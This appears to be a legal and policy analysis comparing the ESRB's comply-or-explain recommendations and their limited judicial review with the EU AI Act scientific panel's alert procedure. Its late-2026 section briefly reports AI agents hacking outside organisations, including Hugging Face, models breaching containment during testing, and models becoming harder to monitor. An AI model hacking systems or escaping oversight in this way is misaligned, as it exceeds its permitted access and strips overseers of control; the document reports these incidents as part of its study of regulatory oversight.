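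These figures weaken the complaint about outside tasks. If 30 tasks take up two posts, each takes about three weeks of one person's time a year. Some take no time at all. For example, one law requires the Commission and the European Banking Authority to work with the ESRB on a report about investment funds that hold euro area government bonds. The deadline passed in December 2021, and by the end of 2025 nobody had asked the ESRB for its contribution. Two or three posts matter to a small office, but cutting these tasks would not give the ESRB the independent analytical capacity that its critics have in mind. The ESRB also cannot make the larger saving on its own, because only the EU's legislators can remove the tasks.

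### The stablecoin recommendation as a test

The ESRB's 2025 recommendation on jointly issued stablecoins tests the duty to explain on an addressee with unusual powers. The EU issuer and its foreign partner each hold reserves for their own share of the coins, but holders cannot tell the coins apart. In a panic, holders from outside the EU might ask the EU issuer for their money, and the issuer would need reserves from its foreign partner. The ESRB pointed out that a foreign authority could then restrict the transfer. The EU's crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, does not explicitly provide for joint issuance and so does not address these risks.

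The General Board adopted the ESRB's *Recommendation on third-country multi-issuer stablecoin schemes* (2025) on 25 September. Its first preference was for the Commission to treat such schemes as not permitted under existing law and to act on this by the end of 2025, about three months after adoption and 40 days after publication in the Official Journal. If the Commission did not do this, the ESRB wanted safeguards. Roux (2025), in *EU equivalence regime needed to allow foreign multi-issued stablecoin, ESRB says*, reported that these included a legal framework for judging whether another country's rules are equivalent to the EU's.

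It is unclear what the Commission replied, or whether the ESRB had assessed its reply by late 2026. The ESRB completed three compliance assessments in the year to March 2026, none of them on stablecoins. A reply could exist but be unpublished, because Article 17 does not require anyone to publish it. An assessment can also take years, as the one on foreign bank branches did.

Even without the outcome, the case shows how the duty to explain changes when the addressee is the Commission. The first request needs no new law. The Commission could publish its reading of the existing law at once, although only the EU's courts can settle what that law means. New legal safeguards could require a legislative proposal, which only the Commission can make in this field. If it makes one, it has done what the ESRB asked, but Parliament and the Council may still reject the proposal or take years to decide.

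The Commission also takes part at every stage. It votes on the General Board, so it can argue against a recommendation addressed to it before having to reply. It is also the institution that would normally take a member state to court for failing to reply, and it cannot sue itself.

A few respondents in 2013 had the opposite worry, that recommendations to the European Commission might intrude on its exclusive right to propose laws. The Commission replied that it "keeps its full autonomy to table a proposal or not". This answers the objection, but a critic could quote the same words as proof that the ESRB is weak.

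Parliament and the Council, however, can also only request a proposal from the Commission, which must give reasons if it declines (Articles 225 and 241 TFEU). The elected Parliament therefore has no more power to obtain a proposal than the ESRB does. Binding powers over the Commission would give the ESRB more power than Parliament in this respect, which helps to explain why nobody has seriously proposed them.

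### The reforms critics wanted and what the legislators did

In 2017 the Commission considered turning the ESRB into an independent authority or moving it to a separate agency. It decided that this would be disproportionate and that the ESRB would lose much of the ECB's expertise. It proposed smaller changes, and Parliament and the Council adopted some of them in 2019.

| Proposal | Who raised it | Result in 2019 |
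|---|---|---|
| Make the ECB an addressee | High-Level Group on the ESRB Review, 2013; European Commission, 2017 | Adopted |
| Make national macroprudential authorities addressees | High-Level Group on the ESRB Review, 2013 | Adopted |
| Give votes to the ECB's supervisory arm and the Single Resolution Board | European Commission, 2017 | Seats, but no votes |
| Appoint a full-time executive to run the ESRB alongside or instead of the ECB's President | European Parliament, 2014; respondents to the 2013 consultation | Left aside |
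| Reduce the size of the General Board | Respondents to the 2013 consultation | Left aside |
| Make publication easier or automatic | Respondents to the 2013 consultation | Left aside |
| Bring finance ministries into the decision | Buiter; respondents to the 2013 consultation | Left aside; officials of national governments excluded |

The legislators mostly updated the ESRB to fit the banking union. They did little about the complaints that it was too weak and too close to its addressees, and they made the ECB's conflict of interest worse. The General Board is also no smaller than the 67 members it had in 2014. Excluding the members from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, it still has 67, because two new non-voting seats offset the two that the United Kingdom gave up.

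Making publication easier was perhaps the most useful of the failed proposals. Publicity is the main pressure the ESRB can apply, yet a minority of 13 can still block it. The rules are the same for a recommendation on, say, bank branch data as for a warning about failing banks, although the fear of causing a panic is a much weaker reason to keep the recommendation secret.

Ferran and Alexander thought the ESRB might eventually gain binding powers, either because it succeeded and legislators trusted it with more power, or because it failed and they wanted to close the gap. Fifteen years later, the ESRB still has no binding powers.

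Schammo describes the economist Charles Goodhart's proposal for a different way to deal with reluctance. Legislators would choose a set of indicators in advance, and if one crossed its threshold, the macroprudential authority would have to use its powers or explain in public why it saw no need to. Applied to the ESRB, this would extend the duty to explain to the General Board, which can currently stay silent about a growing risk without giving a reason.

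## The case that ESRB measures escape legal control

Some lawyers worry that the ESRB's lack of binding powers leaves its measures under too little legal control. A recommendation can press a government or supervisor to change its policy, yet the addressee has almost no way to challenge it in court. Judges could review the ESRB's measures if they were binding orders.

The lawyers who make this argument mostly write about the Commission and the ESAs, whose recommendations and guidelines raise the same problem. Michal Bobek made it in detail as an Advocate General, an adviser who proposes a ruling to the EU's Court of Justice before the judges decide. The legal scholar Giulia Gentile calls the Court's idea of "legally binding effects" formalistic and wants the Court to review soft law directly. Filippo Annunziata, a law professor at Bocconi University, argued on an Oxford Faculty of Law blog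 in 2022 that the Court greatly undervalues the effect of a duty to comply or explain.

The ESRB's high compliance grades support these critics' argument, because they suggest that recommendations are more than advice. But the worry about legal control matters less if the ESRB is as weak as its other critics believe.

### Why the Court will not annul a recommendation

Article 263 TFEU allows states, EU institutions and, under stricter conditions, firms and individuals to ask the EU courts to annul an EU act. For the Council, the Commission and the ECB, it covers acts "other than recommendations and opinions". The ESRB is none of these three. A separate sentence covers acts of the EU's other bodies and agencies that are "intended to produce legal effects vis-à-vis third parties", without mentioning recommendations.

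This difference in wording probably doesn't help the ESRB's addressees. In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same test to the European Banking Authority as to the Commission. Under that test, nobody can bring an annulment action against an act without binding legal effects.

The leading judgment on recommendations is *Belgium v Commission* (Case C-16/16 P, 2018), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2014 the Commission recommended principles for protecting people who gamble online. Belgium asked for the recommendation to be annulled, arguing that it was a "hidden directive". The Court refused, holding that the treaty gives institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade" that is distinct from the power to bind.

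The Court allowed an exception for a measure whose content shows that it is not a "genuine recommendation". To decide this, judges look at the measure's content, its context and its author's powers. The gambling text was a genuine recommendation because its wording was mostly non-mandatory and it expressly left states free to regulate gambling.

The Court added that a breach of procedural rules does not make a recommendation open to annulment. For example, if the General Board adopted a recommendation by a bare majority instead of the required two-thirds, the country concerned could not have it annulled for that reason, provided the text was still a genuine recommendation.

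An ESRB recommendation would almost certainly count as genuine, since the addressee may refuse to follow it. The duty to reply to each recommendation, even if binding, probably does not change this. The guidelines in *FBF* also required any authority that did not comply to reply with reasons, and the Court still found that the guidelines had no binding effects.

The EU courts sometimes look beyond what a measure is called. In Banco Santander's case against the ECB, the General Court (the EU's lower court) held that the bank could challenge an informal email from its supervisors. According to PwC Legal, the email gave the ECB's definitive view of how capital rules applied to some of Santander's tax assets, and it increased the risk of enforcement. The ESRB has no enforcement powers, so its addressees would struggle to make the same argument.

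### Bobek's argument and the reply

Bobek (2017), in *Belgium v Commission*, urged the Court to let Belgium's case proceed. In a 1971 judgment, the Court allowed challenges to all measures "intended to have legal effects", and later judgments added the word "binding". Bobek wanted the Court to return to the 1971 test and ask whether a reasonable addressee would conclude that it was expected to act.

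He suggested looking at how closely the text resembles finished legislation, how precise its requests are, and whether anything encourages compliance, such as reporting, monitoring or published performance tables. The issuer's power to punish the same addressee in a related field would also matter.

Many ESRB recommendations would meet most of these criteria. They contain specific requests and deadlines, and the ESRB publishes grades. The law also requires a report, whereas in the gambling case the Commission had only invited states to report. However, Bobek gave weight to the Commission's role in policing single market rules, and the ESRB has no power to punish anyone.

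Bobek also thought the existing test was circular. An institution chooses a recommendation because it does not intend to bind anyone, and the Court then treats that choice as evidence of the institution's intention. Under this test, even a very detailed recommendation would escape review.

The usual reply is that a measure nobody has to obey needs less review. The Court took this view as early as 1957, in a case Bobek cites about opinions that the European Coal and Steel Community gave to companies. It called the opinions mere advice, which companies were free to follow or ignore. Annulling such advice would leave the recipient no freer than before. Bobek acknowledged another argument for restraint, that institutions use recommendations to try out ideas and would lose this flexibility if anyone could challenge them. He answered that judges would step in only in extreme cases.

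For the ESRB, the reply is convincing when a government disagrees with the advice, because the government can refuse and give its reasons, and a lawsuit might delay a response to a growing risk. The reply is less convincing when the ESRB publishes damaging criticism. A warning about a country's banks could raise their borrowing costs even if the government ignored it. If the ESRB had exceeded its mandate, a court ruling to that effect would have some value for the country and its banks.

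If the Court rejected his test, Bobek wanted it to state clearly that countries could disregard a recommendation completely, including any request for a report, and that national courts could ignore it too. The Court did not state this in its judgment. The part about countries would not have fitted the ESRB anyway, because its founding regulation makes the report compulsory.

### Indirect review through national courts

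A national court deciding a dispute can also ask the Court of Justice, under Article 267 TFEU, whether an EU act is valid. That article does not exclude recommendations.

In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), a 1989 judgment about an occupational disease, the Court held that national judges must take recommendations into consideration when deciding disputes, particularly when a recommendation helps to explain national measures that implement it or supplements binding EU law. Individuals cannot derive rights from the recommendation itself. Bobek pointed out that "take into consideration" could mean almost anything, from interpreting national law to match the recommendation to reading it and then ignoring it.

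In *FBF*, the Court applied *Grimaldi* to the European Banking Authority's guidelines, and it would probably extend *Grimaldi* to the ESRB. A judge hearing a bank's complaint about a capital requirement would then have to consider the ESRB recommendation that led the supervisor to impose it.

**BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka (C-501/18).** In March 2021 the Court declared an EU recommendation invalid for the first time, according to Hubkova (2021). The European Banking Authority had issued it to Bulgarian authorities about protecting deposits at a failing bank. An ESRB recommendation could presumably be invalid too if the ESRB misread the law or went beyond its mandate.

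The Court also held that people harmed by a breach of EU law must be able to rely on a recommendation of this kind when they seek compensation from the state. This part of the ruling is less likely to apply to the ESRB, because the European Banking Authority had used a procedure for dealing with authorities that break EU law. The ESRB usually recommends a choice of policy, such as a mortgage limit, and a country that rejects it has not necessarily broken any law.

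**FBF (C-911/19)**, decided in July 2021, concerns the procedure most like the ESRB's. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products for consumers. National supervisors had to "make every effort to comply" and say within two months whether they would, giving reasons if not. France's supervisor announced that it complied, and the French Banking Federation challenged the announcement in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

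The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the guidelines were not binding, because supervisors could depart from them if they gave reasons. This reasoning would carry over easily to the ESRB, whose regulation does not even require addressees to make every effort to comply. The Court also held that EU law does not require a person questioning a measure's validity to be directly and individually affected by it, although a private party normally must be to bring an annulment action. National law instead decides who may go to court.

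The judges called for "stringent judicial review" of the guidelines even though they were not binding, but in practice they were generous to the authority. Bobek (2021), in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution*, had argued that the guidelines exceeded the authority's powers because they concerned products, while most of the laws they were based on concerned how firms are run. The Commission largely agreed. The Court upheld the guidelines, and Annunziata thinks it relied on the authority's objectives where the legal wording gave it too little support.

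Judges would probably have even fewer standards for reviewing an ESRB recommendation. They could check its subject, addressees, timeline and vote. But the ESRB's mandate covers systemic risk anywhere in the financial system, and a court is unlikely to replace the General Board's judgement of a risk with its own.

### What remains untested for the ESRB

A legal challenge to an ESRB recommendation on mortgages would have to go through the following steps:

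1. The national authority follows the recommendation and limits mortgages.
2. A bank challenges the limit in a national court and argues that the recommendation was invalid.
3. The national court asks the Court of Justice to rule on the recommendation.

If the country refuses to set a limit, there is normally nothing to challenge. Bobek pointed out in 2017 that a state objecting to a recommendation would have to implement it and then challenge it in its own courts, or else contrive a dispute. A bank may therefore have a better route to the Court than the government that received the recommendation, even though the ESRB cannot address recommendations to banks.

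The bank could still fail to get the question referred to the Court of Justice. The authority's power to set the mortgage limit comes from national or EU law, so the limit might stand even if the recommendation were invalid, and the judge would then have no reason to refer the question. Judges may also decline for other reasons. Quelhas reports that the French Banking Federation brought another case about European Banking Authority guidelines after the *FBF* judgment, but the Conseil d'État did not refer it. Even without a referral, the bank can contest the mortgage limit itself, which is the measure that binds it.

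It is also unclear whether an addressee could challenge an ESRB finding that the addressee's reasons were inadequate. In *FBF*, supervisors only had to give reasons, and the Court did not consider a body that judges those reasons and reports the result to other institutions. An addressee could argue that the ESRB had in effect found it in breach of a binding duty. The ESRB could reply that its finding imposes no obligation and does not change the addressee's legal position. The ESRB would probably win under the Court's current test.

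### Why limits on delegation matter less here

The limits on giving powers to EU agencies go back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated powers to two private bodies. The Court held that the Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion to choose between policy goals.

The Court relaxed this approach in 2014 in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12). The case concerned the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. The Court upheld the power because the legislation set specific conditions for its use and judges could review that use.

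These cases mainly concern binding decisions. Because the ESRB only advises, its mandate can be very broad, but the ESRB must still stay within it. In *FBF*, the Court cited the short-selling judgment when reviewing the non-binding guidelines, and said that issuing guidelines freely could undermine the division of powers within the EU.

The limits would matter far more if the ESRB had binding powers. A general power to order any remedy for any systemic risk would be hard to reconcile with the short-selling judgment, so legislators would probably have to specify which measures the ESRB could impose and under what conditions. Addressees could ask the Court to annul its orders. The ESRB would gain authority over a few subjects, but its binding powers would have to be much narrower than its present power to advise.

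### Controls outside the courts

The European Union's founding regulation for the ESRB provides other ways to hold it to account, mostly through the European Parliament.

| Control | Article | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees may publish their views and reasoning | 18(3) | Only if the warning or recommendation is public |
| The Chair attends a parliamentary hearing at least once a year, and more often during widespread financial distress | 19(1) | Parliament cannot overturn a measure |
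| Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the ESRB to examine a specific issue | 19(3) | The ESRB reaches its own conclusions |
| Parliament may request further hearings with the Chair | 19(4) | Parliament cannot overturn a measure |
| The Chair holds confidential talks with leaders of the economic committee at least twice a year | 19(5) | The public does not learn what they discuss |
| The ESRB answers questions from Parliament and the Council | 19(6) | Parliament must keep confidential answers secret |

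The right to publish a response is especially useful to central banks and supervisors, whose staff have secrecy duties and might otherwise hesitate to argue with the ESRB in public. But the regulation does not require the ESRB to publish the response alongside its own text, so readers of a warning may never see it.

The annual hearing must be separate from the sessions in which the ECB's President answers questions about monetary policy. The same person chairs the ESRB, so questions about interest rates could otherwise take up most of the hearing. The Chair cannot send a deputy to the hearing or to the confidential talks.

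These meetings let members of Parliament ask whether the ESRB is doing its job well, but they are less suited to deciding whether a particular recommendation is lawful. Parliament is also not a neutral judge of addressees' complaints, because it may want them to comply. For example, it called on the Commission to follow the ESRB's advice on money market funds.

Article 8 binds the ESRB's members and staff to secrecy, even after they leave, except in the confidential talks with Parliament. This secrecy makes it harder for an addressee to find out how the General Board reached its view.

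Complaints can also go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman could criticise the ESRB for, say, failing to notify an addressee before publication, but could not annul the measure. None of the four judgments on soft law concerned the ESRB, and it is uncertain whether anyone has challenged an ESRB measure in court or complained to the Ombudsman about one.

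## How expert alerts about AI models work under the EU AI Act

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has a narrower job than the ESRB. It alerts only the AI Office, and each alert concerns a particular AI model. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has binding powers over the model's provider. But the AI Office can close an alert without giving a reason.

### Models with systemic risk

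The alerts concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into products such as chatbots by companies. The AI Act's strictest rules for these models apply to those "with systemic risk". Here the term means roughly the danger that a very capable model will cause large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health or security. The harm need not involve the financial system.

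Under Article 51, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can change the threshold, but this figure still applied in July 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

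The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, because a company with better methods can train an equally capable model with less. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, such as the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of users. The provider of a designated model (the company that develops it) must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

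### How the panel issues an alert

The panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" one of two things, under the text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page:

- A general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A general-purpose AI model meets the conditions in Article 51, so it belongs among the models with systemic risk.

The panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert, but the suspicion must be about a particular model, so alerts are poorly suited to industry-wide trends. The ESRB could warn in 2026 about frontier AI models in general, whereas the panel would have to name a model and its provider.

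The articles are not fully consistent. The panel can issue an alert about a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, yet Article 90(3) requires the alert to name a contact at the provider of the model "with systemic risk". Read strictly, that would exclude models the Commission has not yet put in this category, which are the ones the panel may most need to flag. Article 52(4) mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. That omission hardly matters, because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

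The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. One or more experts prepare the alert, which they may do at any time on their own initiative.
2. A majority of all the panel's members votes for it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The panel sends it through a secure online interface, with the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
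4. The AI Office evaluates it within two weeks of receiving the complete alert.
5. The AI Office launches measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act or closes the alert.

The right to start an alert without permission matters because the AI Office requests much of the panel's other work. But experts receive a fee only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid. They can gather evidence at a hearing with outside groups if three members ask for one and the Chair agrees to request it. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, which could reveal the subject of an alert before the panel votes on it.

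The majority for an alert is harder to reach than the one for an ESRB warning, where only the members present count. The panel always needs 31 votes, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against the alert. The panel could reduce this effect by adopting a silence procedure, which the regulation allows. Under this procedure, a proposal normally passes unless enough members object by a deadline.

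### What the AI Office does with an alert

The AI Office has only two weeks to decide on an alert, but it can extend this deadline by asking the panel for more information. The alert then does not count as complete until the panel has supplied the information. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March and the AI Office asks a question on 14 March. If the panel answers on 4 April, the AI Office has until 18 April to decide. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask.

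The rule is also oddly worded. The AI Office may ask "the requesting member" to "substantiate the request", although an alert comes from the whole panel and is not a request. The Commission seems to have copied the phrase from its rule on requests for company information.

By the deadline, the AI Office only has to decide whether to launch a measure, and the investigation itself can take much longer. The AI Act provides for three kinds of measure:

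| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the provider |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, if necessary with the help of independent experts |
| 93 | Request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Article 92 specifically mentions an alert about a concrete risk as a reason for an evaluation. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a measure. An alert can therefore lead to binding action much more directly than an ESRB recommendation.

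The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it launches a measure. If it launches one, the Secretariat consults the panel's Chair and then appoints a rapporteur (the expert who leads a task) and two contributors to advise the Commission.

### Closing an alert without reasons

If the AI Office decides not to take any measure, it "shall close the qualified alert" under Article 19 of the implementing regulation. It does not have to give the panel a reason or inform the AI Board. The panel would presumably see in the online interface that the alert was closed, but Article 19 does not require the AI Office to write to the panel.

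The same regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for less important refusals. The Office must explain why if it refuses a request for the panel's help from a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act in its own country. It must also explain a refusal to obtain company information for the panel.

Regulation 2026/1744 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, added another duty of this kind. A new Article 75(2a) lets national authorities ask the AI Office to examine an AI system that the Office supervises. Like an alert, the request must name the company and describe the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request.

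| Decision by the AI Office | Time limit | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse a national authority the panel's help (Article 14 of the implementing regulation) | Two weeks | Yes |
| To refuse the panel company information (Article 16 of the implementing regulation) | Two weeks | Yes |
| To take no action on a national authority's request about an AI system (Article 75(2a) of the AI Act) | Four months | Yes |
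| To close an alert from the panel (Article 19 of the implementing regulation) | Two weeks | No |

The time limits for requests for the panel's help, requests for company information, and alerts all start when a complete request or alert is received. The AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for company information and on the AI Office's decisions about them. The AI Board will therefore learn that the panel failed to obtain a document, but may never be told that the panel considered a model dangerous and the AI Office disagreed.

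The panel's leaders could tell the AI Board about an alert themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the panel's Chair spoke to the Board on 18 November about the panel's work. But experts must keep confidential information secret, which limits what they could say about a company.

The public may not learn of a closed alert either. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless this would reveal trade secrets or other protected information. The regulation has no explicit rule on publishing alerts, and it is unclear whether an alert counts as an opinion.

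### Whether general EU law fills the gap

EU law also has general duties to give reasons. Article 296 TFEU requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The panel could point out that the implementing regulation calls the AI Office's choice a "decision".

This argument would probably fail. Article 296 concerns legal acts, and closing an alert changes nobody's legal position, since the provider keeps the same duties and the panel may send another alert. Article 41 protects people in their dealings with EU institutions. The experts write to the AI Office as its official advisers and have no personal stake in the answer.

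The Court of Justice has also given the Commission wide freedom not to act. In *Star Fruit* (1989), it held that a company could not challenge the Commission's refusal to take a member state to court. A specific regulation requires the Commission to give companies reasons when it rejects their complaints about breaches of competition law, but the AI Act has no such provision for the panel.

EU citizens and residents can request the Commission's documents about a closed alert. The Commission may withhold documents to protect business secrets or an investigation. The right covers only existing documents, so if no official wrote down why the AI Office closed the alert, a request will not reveal the reason. A court might extend one of the general duties to closed alerts, but a duty in the implementing regulation would be far more dependable.

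### How the panel obtains company information

The panel cannot demand anything from a provider. A rapporteur who needs information from one must ask the AI Office, with the authorisation of at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60). The rapporteur has to show that the task cannot be done without the information and that the request covers no more than the task requires.

The AI Office then decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If so, it may prepare a Commission decision requesting the material from the provider. Before seeing it, the rapporteur must promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how the experts will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

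This procedure works better for work that the AI Office has requested than for alerts that experts start themselves. It requires a rapporteur, but the Commission decides whether to appoint one, so experts preparing their own alert may not have one. The AI Office could also reply that the panel doesn't need the data, because an alert requires only a suspicion. The ESRB has a similar problem with data on individual firms.

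Even a successful request has limited use in a vote, because only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in all, may see the material. If 31 members vote for the alert, at least 28 of them must rely on their colleagues' judgement of evidence they have not seen.

In practice, the panel may depend mostly on published research, companies' safety reports, news of incidents and its members' own tests. These could be enough for an alert about a model already on the market, but the panel would find it much harder to spot a danger that appears only in the provider's internal records.

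### How independent the experts are

Outside experts hold all the votes on the panel, unlike on the ESRB's General Board. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions. During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of AI companies can serve. Experts must publicly declare any interest that could appear to compromise them, including any involving close family, and update the declaration when something changes.

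Unlike many of the ESRB's addressees, the AI Office has no vote on the alerts it receives. It has influence through the European Commission's Secretariat for the panel, which it provides together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Secretariat manages conflicts of interest, and the panel needs its agreement to adopt rules of procedure.

The Commission also appoints the experts and decides every two years whether to renew their terms. It can dismiss those who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The regulation does not list an unwelcome alert as a ground for dismissal, but an expert who wants a second term may still hesitate to press an alert that the AI Office does not want.

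### Where things stood in late 2026

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor AI models from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But it appointed the panel that sends the alerts only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent one for the first ten of those twelve months.

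The panel has its full 60 members, mostly academics. Each of the 27 EU member states has at least one national on it, and 11 members come from countries outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the rules allow. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair and Nicolas Moës as Vice-Chair, according to the European Commission.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The July amendment to the AI Act entitled the AI Office to "adequate resources" but did not specify a budget or number of posts. The amendment did not change the articles on alerts, designation and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

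Shortly before the new powers took effect, an AI agent from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article also noted doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

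The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If such a model escaped its test environment, the scientific panel might have no legal basis for an alert, even if the danger were concrete.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, self-improving AI and the difficulty of monitoring models. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in *The EU AI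 Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

So the experts influenced the AI Office's first enforcement actions without, as far as is publicly known, issuing an alert. When the AI Office already wants to investigate, informal advice may be quicker than a vote that needs 31 supporters. The formal procedure matters more when the experts are worried and the AI Office is not, but that is also when the AI Office is most likely to close an alert.

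By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any alert. It had apparently not published the panel's rules of procedure either, although the regulation requires it to do so once the panel has adopted them. The AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, approved their own rules in November. Until the panel's rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether silence counts as consent in a vote on an alert, or whether an expert with a conflict of interest must abstain.

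## Which ESRB features an AI alert procedure could copy

The most obvious feature to copy is the duty to give reasons. The addressee of an ESRB recommendation must justify doing nothing, while the AI Office can close an expert alert without explaining why. Other ESRB features would help less, and some would fit AI alerts badly.

| Feature | ESRB | AI alerts | Worth copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Addressee must report its action or substantiate inaction | AI Office may close an alert without reasons | Yes |
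| Deadline | Set in each recommendation | Two weeks for every alert | Only for reporting results |
| Judging the answer | General Board decides whether it is adequate | Nobody does | Yes, as a non-binding opinion |
| Report on a poor answer | Confidential notice to Parliament, the Council and the relevant ESAs | AI Board hears of measures, not of closures | Yes, with few details |
| Votes | Majority of those present for a warning, two-thirds of votes cast for a recommendation | 31 of 60 for every alert | Not yet |
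| Publication | Separate vote, two-thirds of votes cast | No explicit rule | Yes, but with a lower threshold |
| Right of reply | Addressee may publish its views | No explicit rule | Yes, mainly for the company |

### Published proposals

In November 2024, while the Commission was drafting the panel's rules, the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* proposed something close to a duty to answer. The institute wanted the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision on every alert, including decisions to do nothing, while protecting trade secrets. One of its reasons was that many businesses build products on the AI models concerned and could plan ahead if they knew stricter rules were coming.

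The institute also objected to the draft's requirement of a qualified majority for alerts. The final regulation of March 2025 requires only a simple majority, but it does not require the AI Office to publish a summary.

The institute's proposal is weaker than act or explain because it calls for a summary of the decision but does not expressly mention reasons, and it gives nobody the task of judging any reasons given. It is stronger in that the summary would be public from the start.

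Other proposals would create new international bodies. Canada wants a Technology Stability Board for AI, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the need urgent on 3 December 2026 (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk 2026) reported that three civil society groups had already asked EU leaders in an open letter to support the idea. It also noted that the EU backs an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

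Such a body might resemble the ESRB in watching for dangers across borders, but these reports mention no duty on regulators to answer it, and the Future of Life Institute does not refer to the ESRB. The case for copying particular features must therefore rest on the two sets of legal texts and the ESRB's record.

### Three differences that limit the comparison

**A named company's product.** The ESRB addresses public authorities and rarely needs to name a firm. Its 2026 warning about frontier AI models named no developer, but the background report, ESRB (2026), used Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as examples. They were the only two such models that developers had publicly announced.

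The scientific panel, by contrast, has to identify the provider in every alert. If a mistaken alert became public, the provider could lose customers even after the AI Office had closed the alert. If a correct one leaked, it could show attackers what the model can do. The provider also has the most to lose from an alert, but under act or explain the AI Office would have to answer it.

The ESRB can send the same recommendation to dozens of authorities and publish a grade for each, so an authority that lags behind stands out. AI alerts would all go to the AI Office, a single regulator with binding powers. Nobody could compare its responses with those of a more diligent authority, so most of the peer pressure that the ESRB relies on would disappear.

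However, the Commission can act through the AI Office without waiting for new legislation. The open letter urged the Commission to use all its powers, including fines, when following up on its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's main problem is therefore likely to be getting one busy office to examine its evidence properly.

The ESRB has more than fifteen years of practice to learn from, while the panel is six months old and has no known alerts. According to the European Commission, members were still deciding the scope of their first projects when they met on 23 November. Nobody knows how often the AI Office will close alerts, or whether it will give reasons voluntarily. This is a good reason to start with changes that take little effort and are easy to reverse.

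### A written answer with reasons

The AI Office already has to decide what to do about each alert. If it decides properly, it will have a reason, and writing that reason down should take hours, not weeks. The panel would then know whether to run better tests, ask a lawyer or drop the matter.

The legislators also seem to have expected alerts to have consequences. In the AI Act's introductory reasons, reproduced in part on the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, they describe alerts as notices that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But this is only a recital, and under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. If the AI Office decides not to investigate an alert, giving reasons would be a modest form of follow-up.

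The main argument against a duty to explain is that it could produce paperwork without improving decisions. If officials in the small evaluation unit expect others to criticize their reasons in detail, they may spend days clearing a cautious text with lawyers. The ESRB's compliance grades also show that an addressee can satisfy such a duty while changing very little.

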